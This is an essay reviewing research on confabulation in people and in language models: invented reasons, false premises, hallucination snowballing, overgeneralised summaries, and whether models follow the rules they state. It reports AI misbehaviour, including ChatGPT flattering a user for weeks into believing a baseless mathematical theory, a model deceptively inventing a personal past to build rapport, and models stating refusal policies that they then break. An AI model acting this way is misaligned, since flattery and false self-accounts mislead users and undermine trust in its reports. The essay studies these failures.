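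Bortolotti adds that a person who makes up a reason often has to accept other unsupported beliefs to go with it, which she calls further ill-groundedness. Someone who chose the stockings on the right because of their position, but explains that they were the brightest, now also believes something false about the stockings. A manager whose unconscious bias led her to hire Tim rather than Arya may say that Tim was more confident, and so come to believe that Arya lacked confidence. But if a shopper picks a nightgown because of its position, says she picked it for its softness, and it really is the softest, she is wrong about her reason without gaining a false belief about the nightgowns.

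In all these examples, the additional beliefs concern the same stockings, candidates or children as the original claim. They support that claim, whereas an invented principle also has implications for new cases. The closest parallel to such a principle in Bortolotti's account is what people come to believe about themselves. The manager may now see herself as someone who values confidence in her staff and rely on that belief when she next chooses a candidate, so a made-up reason for one decision can become a general rule.

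### Why people explain instead of saying "I don't know"

People who confabulate usually do not realise they lack the answer. Bortolotti gives several reasons why people may miss the right explanation. They may never have heard of position effects, or they may dislike what the explanation implies about them, as when a manager refuses to believe that she is prejudiced. The right explanation may also sound absurd. Nisbett and Wilson thought it would seem "outrageous" to most people that a nightgown's place in a row could affect judgements of its quality.

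That explains the missing knowledge but not the urge to fill the gap. Coltheart (2017), in *Confabulation and conversation*, attributes the urge to a general "drive for causal understanding", an idea he takes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. She proposed that the human mind has a system for building causal theories, and that people enjoy the "aha!" moment of finding an explanation because the pleasure keeps them using the system. The system evolved because it is usually right, but it can produce false explanations, just as the visual system can produce illusions. On this view, brain damage gives patients an abnormal experience, and they try to explain it, as anyone would.

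Hypnosis experiments provide some support. Experimenters told volunteers under hypnosis that they would see a stranger in the mirror. When the volunteers saw their own reflections, some decided that there must be another room behind the glass, and others that the experimenters had found a lookalike. The volunteers had no brain damage, so the strange experience seems to have been enough to produce these explanations.

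Örulv and Hydén think this overlooks the purpose of what people like Martha say. Martha was puzzled by a television in what she took to be her living room, and concluded that it was hers and that she paid the licence fee. In other conversations she spoke proudly of supporting herself and welcoming people into her home. Her explanations preserved an identity that mattered to her, and Örulv and Hydén argue for understanding them as stories with a purpose rather than as failed theories.

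Stammers combines the two accounts. She agrees with Coltheart that confabulations come from the system that builds causal theories, but adds that people prefer explanations with "resonance", meaning themes that feel meaningful to them and their listeners. In her example, Robin loses his debit card, buys sour milk and fails his driving test in one week. The events have separate, dull causes, but Robin prefers his horoscope, which connects them and describes his lack of preparation as the natural confidence of an Aries. Children learn from the adults around them to tell meaningful stories, so Stammers thinks that culture has "hijacked" a system that evolved for finding causes. She also cites an experiment in which six-year-olds describing a series of pictures made more story-like statements when the pictures were jumbled than when their order made sense.

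Robin's explanation is closer to an explanatory framework than anything Henry or Martha said, because astrology makes claims about everyone born under a given sign. But Robin applied an existing false principle to his week rather than inventing one.

Bortolotti also argues that confabulation has benefits. An explanation such as "I chose it because it was softer" helps people see themselves as competent and acting for reasons, and people who see themselves this way tend to persist longer and solve problems better. The explanation can also connect one choice to a person's other choices in a consistent way. And it gives other people something to discuss and correct, which "I just picked one" does not. Bortolotti and Cox (2009) had already complained in *'Faultless' ignorance* that definitions of confabulation list only its drawbacks.

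Bortolotti accepts that an accurate explanation would teach the person more, but replies that it is often unavailable and would flatter them less. Her argument is convincing for Martha, whose mistakes about coffee harm nobody, but weaker for the manager, whose good opinion of herself harms Arya. A user of a language model is in Arya's position. When a model makes up a rule, the user doesn't get the benefit of feeling competent. The user could benefit only from the chance to challenge a stated reason, and only if they know enough to do so.

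### The word moves to language models

Many researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for false output. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, gave three reasons: the word does not imply that models perceive anything, it is less insulting to people with mental illness, and it describes something healthy people also do. They defined confabulation as a "narrative impulse", a tendency to fill gaps with a consistent story, which they considered potentially valuable. To test this, they used a program that scores how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1. In three collections of dialogue, false or unsupported replies scored higher than truthful ones.

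| Collection | Who wrote the false or unsupported replies | Average score, false or unsupported | Average score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and early models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The differences in the first two collections are fairly large, but people wrote all of the first and some of the second. In the only collection based on ChatGPT, the difference is small. Sui and colleagues also report that more story-like replies were more coherent. This result was statistically significant across about 65,000 replies, but how story-like a reply was barely predicted its coherence (the pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.004). Their results are therefore better evidence of how people pad out a conversation than of how models do, and all the models are now old.

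More recent work uses "confabulation" in narrower and incompatible ways. Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident errors that no rewording of the question corrects. They call errors that some rewording does correct "semantic illusions", after a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) instead apply "confabulation" to wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. A false rule that a model repeats however the question is phrased is therefore a confabulation by Kim and colleagues' definition but not by Farquhar and colleagues'.

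*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) applies Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to language models. It measures how confidently a model delivers an answer, how much it elaborates, and how far its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. It classes long, confident inventions as spontaneous and brief wrong answers as provoked. The test covered 200 answers to trivia questions from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them (29% spontaneous, 37% provoked). Without the reasoning step, it declined to answer 69% of the time. Its accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without.

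The change from refusing to inventing is striking, but a single model with 1.5 billion parameters is poor evidence about the leading systems of 2026, which are vastly larger. The borrowed labels are also misleading, because every answer was a reply to a direct question and clinicians would class them all as provoked. The measurements separate long, confident errors from short, hesitant ones. That distinction is still useful, since an invented principle with supporting examples would normally fall into the first group.

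### Missing knowledge, and admitting it

Henry could not have remembered the length of his marriage however the doctor phrased the question. Rewording doesn't help with some model errors either, such as many wrong birthdays, but Kim and colleagues found that it helped with most of the errors they tested. They asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trivia questions, using about ten wordings of each. Of the questions the models initially got wrong, 62% were semantic illusions, meaning that at least one variation produced the right answer. Only 36% were confabulations by their definition, and even that figure is an upper limit because another wording might have worked.

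Another of Bortolotti's obstacles may have a counterpart in models, though this is speculation. She observes that people can pass over a true explanation because it sounds stranger than a false one. A genuine digit test for 7 looks much less natural than adding up the digits, as rule B does. A program trained to produce likely text might therefore favour the false rule even if the true one appears in its training data.

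Models differ from patients more sharply in how easily they can be prompted to express uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell from 36% of the wrongly answered questions to 4%, while expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability to recognize what they don't know, since a single expression of uncertainty across all the variations was enough to reclassify a question, and an instruction that mentions "I don't know" makes those words more likely anyway. The effect is still large for one added sentence. Confabulation seems to persist in people because they don't notice the gap, but much of it may persist in these models because their instructions don't say that leaving a gap is acceptable. This agrees with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that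 tests reward guessing.

The remaining 4% deserve the most attention because the models asserted a falsehood under every wording, even when they were free to decline. Those cases look most like Henry's. But the experiment gives no figures for invented rules, because it used trivia questions with one-word answers.

### Can a model be sincere?

Definitions of human confabulation separate it from lying: Henry, for example, believes what he says about his children. A definition for models could require only that the model not intend to deceive, or also that it believe what it asserts. The first requirement is easy to meet, since even a broken thermometer meets it. The second assumes that models have beliefs, which philosophers dispute.

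Two papers reach opposite conclusions about fairly similar behaviour. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) studied prompts that tell a model to use an "Examples" section that does not exist. The models often responded as if it did. The paper likens this to provoked confabulation and suggests that models "may honestly believe" in the missing section. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) examined models that invent a past for themselves to build rapport, for instance by claiming to have volunteered on a crisis line. When a user described a personal experience and invited the model to share one too, one reasoning model did this on about 40% of turns. The paper calls the behaviour "self-confabulation" but also a deception, arguing that a model has no past, so any story about one must be false.

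The two labels cannot both be right in their ordinary senses, because by Bortolotti's definition someone who knowingly tells a false story is lying, not confabulating. In the paper, the invented past appeared in the model's written reasoning about as often as in its replies (39% and 36%), which is some evidence that the model did not use its reasoning to plan a lie. But telling the model not to make up a past removed the behaviour, whereas telling Henry to stop could not have cured him.

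A third use of the word makes the problem worse. Sui and colleagues mention research that defines confabulation in a model as a mismatch between its output and an estimate of the truth based on measurements of its internal activity. On that definition, confabulation would be the model's version of insincerity. For most purposes it is better to leave sincerity aside and ask whether the claim had adequate grounds and whether "I don't know" would have been the right answer, because both questions have answers even if models have no beliefs.

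### Explaining oneself and explaining the world

In the experiments with stockings and photographs, people explained their own behaviour. Models do that too. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found that a model described the school method of addition when its internal calculation had worked differently. Chacón Sartori calls such output a "structural analog" of confabulation, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the causes it describes. But a false rule about divisibility by 7 is a claim about numbers, and its truth doesn't depend on how the model works.

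This difference makes errors about oneself harder to check than errors about the world. Only the shoppers could have observed how they chose, and perhaps not even they could, whereas anyone who can divide can check a claim about 91. An error about oneself can therefore last a lifetime without anyone being able to refute it.

The two kinds of error may nevertheless have a common source. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers apparently answered a question about themselves by asking what would make anyone prefer a pair of stockings. This is a way of explaining the world, and they used it in the one case where they might have had better information. A language model learns from text full of such explanations, so it can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about people, models resemble people in relying on plausibility instead of evidence, whether they are explaining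 themselves or something else.

The resemblance is weakest in whether the general principle is true, which is the feature that matters most for invented principles. Nisbett and Wilson stress that the theories people rely on are often true, and that people go wrong by applying them to the wrong case. For example, a close weave is a fair reason to like a pair of stockings, and shovels do clean chicken sheds. In most of the human evidence, then, the general principle is sound and only its application to the case is false. Rule B's principle is itself false, though many of its verdicts are right.

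Nisbett and Wilson do describe one way people might also make up the general part. Someone who has no ready theory connecting a cause with an effect may search loosely associated ideas for one and settle on whatever seems similar enough. This would fit rule B well, since "divisible", "digits" and "sum" appear together in textbook accounts of divisibility by 3 and 9. But it was a conjecture, and none of the experiments described here tested it. The effect on a listener also differs, because a shopper who wrongly credits the weave for her choice still gives her listener a sensible idea about stockings, whereas a reader who believes rule B is left with a false idea about every whole number.

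## How a model comes to state an invented principle

Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing, which they built around facts like birthdays, explains why a model answers when it doesn't know, but not where the content of a false rule comes from. That content can come from a falsehood in the question, an earlier mistake in the same answer, a true finding stated too broadly, or a user who helps develop the theory. Most of the relevant experiments counted false details rather than false principles, so how well their results explain false principles is partly a matter of judgement.

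### Credit for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing, and to support this they checked how ten popular tests of language models award points. Nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

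"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering, so it should decline. Under the usual marking, which deducts nothing for a mistake, it can expect 0.6 points, so it should guess.

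Kalai and colleagues' argument extends to invented rules, though they don't discuss them. Suppose a test asks whether 91 is divisible by 7, gives one point for a correct answer and ignores the explanation. A model that is 60% sure of its answer expects 0.6 points whether or not it adds a false rule. If the grader also gives half a point for any explanation that sounds convincing, a model that can always invent one raises its expected score to 1.1 points.

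This explains why a model might state a rule, but not why it would state a false one when textbooks contain the true one. Kalai and colleagues describe a second category of error that fits better, in which a pattern exists but the model has not captured it. One example is an early kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "was completely out of", it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because it no longer has access to the "She" or "He" that began the sentence. Similarly, a model might learn that divisibility rules involve adding digits without learning why that works for 9.

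The theory counts any answer containing falsehoods as one error, regardless of how many there are or how serious they are. So although it can predict that a model will sometimes be wrong about 91, it can't predict whether the model will give a bare "no" or add a false rule.

### Questions that contain a falsehood

In April 2025, people discovered that Google would explain sayings they had just made up. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that AI Overviews, the automated answers above the search results, explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you can't trick the same person twice. The programmer Simon Willison found that adding the word "meaning" to any invented phrase was enough to get an explanation. When he tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", the explanation was that even a well-intentioned person can't stop a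 large, destructive event.

If the sayings existed, both interpretations might well be right. The mistake was accepting that they existed, as the word "meaning" had implied. An invented meaning is general, since it covers every future use of the phrase, but it does little damage because nobody else uses the phrase.

Some models may accept a fake idiom because they can't tell that it is fake. *FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested whether six models could identify 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs. The researchers wrote or generated these, some by changing a word in a real one and others by imitating the grammar or imagery of proverbs. GPT-4.1 did relatively well, but most of the others struggled to tell good fakes from real expressions. Models also invented idioms themselves. When asked for a Persian idiom describing someone who feels superior to others, one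 model offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom.

The same weakness matters more in medicine. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up test, sign or disease. One example, listed in HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, is "renal stormblood rebound echo". Six models produced 5,400 answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the made-up detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompts. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words did not change the rates significantly.

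A warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the warning as one line saying that the information provided might be inaccurate. In a later test, reported in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the made-up detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o. With a warning, it did so in under 8%, so it could usually avoid the error but tended not to by default.

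An invented disease resembles an invented principle because a doctor could apply it to later patients and it seems to explain the symptoms. But the researchers supplied the name, and they counted any elaboration, however slight. The rates are therefore an upper limit on how often the models produced a full explanatory framework.

How the question introduces the falsehood also matters. A user might state that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then ask what the capital is, which invites a correction. Or the user might ask for a good hotel near parliament in Australia's capital, Sydney. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared such wordings for 25 facts, using one Italian model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 facts when the question presupposed it and asked about something else,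 but for only one to four when the prompt asserted it and then asked for the truth. Readings of the model's internal activity suggest that it sometimes still represented the right answer. The result is consistent with the medical studies, where the made-up detail was one item in a case and the question was about the patient.

Later studies have found the problem in other fields. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Forty-five of the questions contained something made up, such as a brand of brackets or a treatment protocol. Of the 500 answers, 449 contained unsupported material, but much of it was references that the researchers could not trace. Only 65 answers (13%) contained errors that could have changed a patient's treatment. Those 65 were concentrated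 in the same questions across models, which suggests that the question matters more than the choice of model. However, part of that pattern comes from the scoring rules, which made it hard for an answer to an ordinary question to be counted among the 65.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) extends this to programming by giving 17 models requests that no program could fulfil or that relied on things that do not exist. Of the resulting hallucinations, 21% were programs that ran without trouble and whose only fault was a false description of what they did. The three models that hallucinated least flagged a problem in 29% of their hallucinations before going ahead, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. BullshitBench, a collection of nonsensical questions, tests more directly whether models object.

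### True details around a false centre

Some models resist a falsehood at first but accept it when the user persists. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, chatted with twelve models about 1,000 popular films. After asking about favourite characters and scenes, they asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". If a model resisted, they said they meant an explicit reference. About 11.6% of the films contain one.

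| Model | Confirmed a reference after the first question | Confirmed after either question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.6% | 78.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 40.9% | 53.3% |

Another language model did the grading and made some mistakes, but the gap between 11.6% and 53.3% is too wide for those mistakes to explain. The Claude models' figures are below the true rate, so the models must have failed to confirm some real references. Their resistance may therefore reflect general reluctance as well as better knowledge of films.

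The invented scenes were convincing partly because much of their content was true. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that the models often put accurate historical details about Hitler in fictional scenes with the film's real characters. A reader who checked those details would find them correct and might trust the rest of the scene.

A false rule can gain support in the same way as an invented scene, although the scene concerns only one film and so is not a principle. Rule B, the false digit test for 7, sounds more plausible next to the true rules for 3 and 9, and checking those two rules would not reveal the error.

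### Defending the first answer

A model that answers before it explains has to justify its answer even if it is wrong. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Over 95% of the answers began with "Yes" or "No". GPT-4 was right 17% of the time and ChatGPT 40%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685.

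The researchers then asked the same model about the false claim alone in a new conversation, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had made these claims because the claims were consistent with a wrong first word, and named the effect "hallucination snowballing".

One explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it outputs each token. Testing whether a large number is prime, or tracing a route through many flights, takes more sequential steps than this limit allows, so an immediate "yes" or "no" is little better than a guess. The model then predicts the rest of its answer from text that includes that word. In ordinary writing, reasons that follow a "no" usually support it, so the most likely continuation is a reason for "no", whether or not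 a good one exists.

The low scores exaggerate the models' ignorance. Every number in the test was prime, so a model inclined to answer "no" would get nearly all of them wrong. That inclination could also explain why the models rejected the factors they had given, because "no" was always the right answer to the follow-up question. But it cannot explain the results on the senator and flight questions, where the models first answered "yes" and then "no" when asked to check.

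Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. However, in about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, it made a false claim that it could identify as false when shown the claim separately. Reasoning models, which OpenAI and others began to release in late 2024, by default work through a problem before answering. This makes them much less likely to commit to a wrong answer with the first word, but an early error in the reasoning can still affect what follows.

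More recent models show a similar effect in longer answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had openly available models write long factual answers and checked each claim. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was too. The ratio rose from 1.08 for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 for one with 8 billion. Difficult topics may explain some of this, since a model that knows little about a subject will make several errors in a row. Chakrabarti tried to reduce that problem by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

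The figures don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, compared with 29% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the bigger model was more accurate in both cases. Bigger models lose more accuracy over a long answer because they start out more accurate. On one set of questions, the largest Qwen3 model's error rate rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

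An experiment gives better evidence that one error helps cause the next. As a model wrote, Chakrabarti compared its next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two diverged, he made the model less likely to choose tokens on which they disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. Making the change only between two false claims prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. The stronger model may have contributed some knowledge, but the effect of intervening only after the first error suggests that what happens after that error matters.

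A factorisation like 13 × 745 supports a verdict on one number and implies nothing about others. A general rule can also support a verdict, as ChatGPT's false rule about three-digit primes did in the prime-number puzzle. Snowballing explains why a model gives a reason at that point, but not why the reason is sometimes a rule and sometimes a made-up fact. The question may influence this. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a simulated user introduces a falsehood about a picture and then asks for causes or comparisons. Models that accept the falsehood can reason quite logically from it to further false claims. Asking why something false is true invites an explanation, and a general principle is a natural one to give.

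### Findings stated too broadly

A model can also produce a false principle from a true source by leaving out the limits of a finding, such as the fact that a blood-pressure drug was tested only on adults under 50. Even changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" can do this, because the present tense suggests a general effect rather than a result in the patients of one trial.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) measures how often this happens. The researchers compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for claims about a studied group that had become claims about people in general, past results restated in the present tense, and descriptions that had become recommendations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73%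 of cases, even when prompted for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

They also compared the models' summaries with summaries by human experts. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio between the percentages is smaller than the ratio between the odds. If 20% of human summaries contained a broad generalisation, for example, the figure for the models would be about 55%, which is less than three times as high.

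Not every broader claim is false. Researchers usually test a drug on a few hundred patients to learn how it might affect others, and many findings do hold beyond the group studied. The experiment measured changes in scope, so it doesn't show how many of the resulting principles were wrong. It also tested models from early 2025 and before, and the trend it found may not have continued.

Still, this is the best evidence that models produce general claims without adequate support, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted generalisations directly. Such errors may also last longer than rule B. A slightly overbroad medical claim holds for most of the patients a reader meets, so experience will rarely contradict it. But the claim has a source, so a reader can check it.

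### Theories built in conversation

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. When Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT praised the idea. Over the next three weeks they developed it into a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers "emerge" over time rather than being fixed. Brooks spent about 300 hours on the conversation and wrote some 90,000 words, while ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* obtained the full transcript and reported the story that August.

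ChatGPT soon told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and communications, and he began warning government agencies. Other supposed uses ranged from astronomy to levitation. Brooks had not finished high school and could not check the mathematics. He asked more than 50 times whether the ideas were real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, found that it confused the technical meanings of terms with loose everyday ones.

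Chronoarithmics met all three conditions for an explanatory framework. It was general, it was presented as an explanation of why things were so, and it had no adequate source. It also led to false conclusions about one new subject after another. Brooks and ChatGPT invented it together. Brooks supplied a vague intuition and his questions, and ChatGPT supplied the terminology, the apparent proofs and most of the applications.

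Several of the causes already described probably contributed. Brooks's questions increasingly took the theory for granted, and each reply had to fit a growing record of earlier praise. Training may have made this worse, because people who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran automatic classifiers on part of the transcript. They labelled more than 85% of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks.

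One conversation can't show how often this happens, and few people talk to a chatbot about one idea for 300 hours. But the end of this conversation resembles Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Brooks described the theory to Google's Gemini, which had no part in the conversation, and Gemini put the chance that the theory was real at close to zero. When Hill and Freedman then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 continue parts of the original transcript, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

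A model may therefore reject a theory in a new conversation and support it in the middle of an old one. A new conversation is a useful check for someone in Brooks's position if they ask whether the theory is true, rather than how best to apply it, which assumes that it is true.

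## Whether the model applies the principle it states

When a model states a false rule, it may also follow that rule in other cases, like a schoolboy who always writes down the digit he should carry. Or it may have generated the rule only to support one answer, and may not follow it in the next conversation. A rule of this second kind can still mislead, but the further errors come from readers who apply it rather than from the model.

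### Testing a stated rule on new cases

To test whether a model applies a principle it states, a researcher asks it a question and notes any general principle in the answer. The researcher then works out what the principle implies about cases the answer did not mention, asks the model about each case in a fresh conversation, and compares its answers with the implied ones.

Rule B, the false digit test for 7, wrongly implies that 16 is divisible by 7 and that 91 is not. A model that has stated rule B could answer the two divisibility questions in four ways.

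| Is 16 divisible by 7? | Is 91 divisible by 7? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model applies rule B |
| No | Yes | The model divides correctly and ignores rule B |
| No | No | The model leans towards "no", or fails to recognise 91 as 7 × 13 |
| Yes | Yes | The model leans towards "yes", or guesses |

The answer about 16 is more informative. A model might reject 91 just because it looks like a prime number, but there is little reason other than the digit sum to think that 16 is a multiple of 7. Two answers are still weak evidence, since a model that guessed at random would match rule B on both a quarter of the time. Testing all ten numbers up to 100 that rule B wrongly accepts would give stronger evidence, since a guessing model would accept all of them only about once in a thousand attempts.

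The test must include cases where rule B gives the wrong answer. A model that ignores the rule and divides correctly will still match the rule's answers on 79 of the first hundred numbers, and a model that always answers "no" will match them on 87. So high agreement over all hundred numbers would be no evidence that the model uses the rule.

The conversations have to be fresh because a rule that the model has already stated can influence its later answers. For example, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), language models judged whether a text broke any of a set of rules. Their overall verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same response, but conflicted with the verdicts they gave when they judged each rule separately.

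Some stated rules can't be tested on new cases. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes puzzles in which models had to find the rule behind several examples. Sometimes a model's "rule" was only a list of cases, one for each example. Such a list may describe every example accurately but imply nothing about a new one.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

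*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this test to explanations in general, most of which are not invented principles. In the paper's example, a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly" should also say that penguins can. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their answers to yes-or-no questions, and the same two models wrote follow-up questions. People then judged which answer, if any, each explanation implied for the follow-up questions, and found an implied answer for about 59% of them.

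GPT-4's answers matched those implied by its explanations 81% of the time when it reasoned before answering the original question, and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5's answers matched about 77% of the time. In one failure, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it said no.

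In a check on their method that comes closer to testing invented principles, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model normally answered correctly and made it explain the wrong answer instead. The share of later answers that matched the explanation fell from 83% to 38%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the model usually did not follow the reasons it had given. But the researchers chose the false answers, and the model normally knew the correct ones. A model that makes an error unprompted may have no correct knowledge to fall back on.

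People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's answers. Explanations that covered a wider range of cases predicted the answers no better or worse. Readers therefore can't use how convincing or general a principle sounds to judge whether the model will follow it.

These percentages don't show how much the explanations helped, because a reader can often guess a model's second answer from its first. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations improved such predictions. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of people or situations and asked for a two-way decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the decision on a similar case that differed in one or two details, with and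 without the explanation. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has added 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement.

Explanations help predict what a model will do, but they provide less than half of the possible improvement in prediction. Part of the shortfall arises because models don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, explanations provided 36% of the possible improvement, and even a perfect predictor could have achieved only 78%.

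In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the vehicle continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men, even though the numbers were still equal and the principle still applied. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. This inconsistency would be expected if the models were improvising.

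Even a successful prediction doesn't prove that the model used its stated reason. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced 28% to 33% of the possible improvement in prediction, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The originals were consistently better, so they probably contained some self-knowledge, but an outsider could have supplied most of the useful information. Strangers' guesses did similarly well in Nisbett and Wilson's research.

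The benefit also depends on who is predicting and how researchers build the new cases. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers. The explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model gained less mainly because it already predicted fairly well without them.

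*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied the setting most like invented principles, explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, and its results are the least encouraging. Explanations by two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not help any of five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

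### Stating a rule without following it

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) ran nearly the same test as the one for rule B, but with rules of conduct. Four models described their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request. Mittal worked out what each policy implied, then gave the same models requests of each kind in fresh conversations. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini behaved as its policies implied 80% of the time, GPT-4.1 55%, DeepSeek-V3.1 29% and Llama 3.3 25%. The score for o4-mini leaves out 13 kinds of request for which its stated policy was too vague to test. When models broke their policies, they had usually claimed they would never help with something and then helped.

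A policy on refusals is a poor substitute for a claim about the world when testing whether a model applies what it states, because training can make the model helpful in ways that conflict with its descriptions of itself. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) instead tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time.

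The models were much worse at using concepts than at defining them. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they misjudged whether an example fitted it a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. When they had to write an example or edit one to fit, they failed about 40% of the time. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that the lines did not fit.

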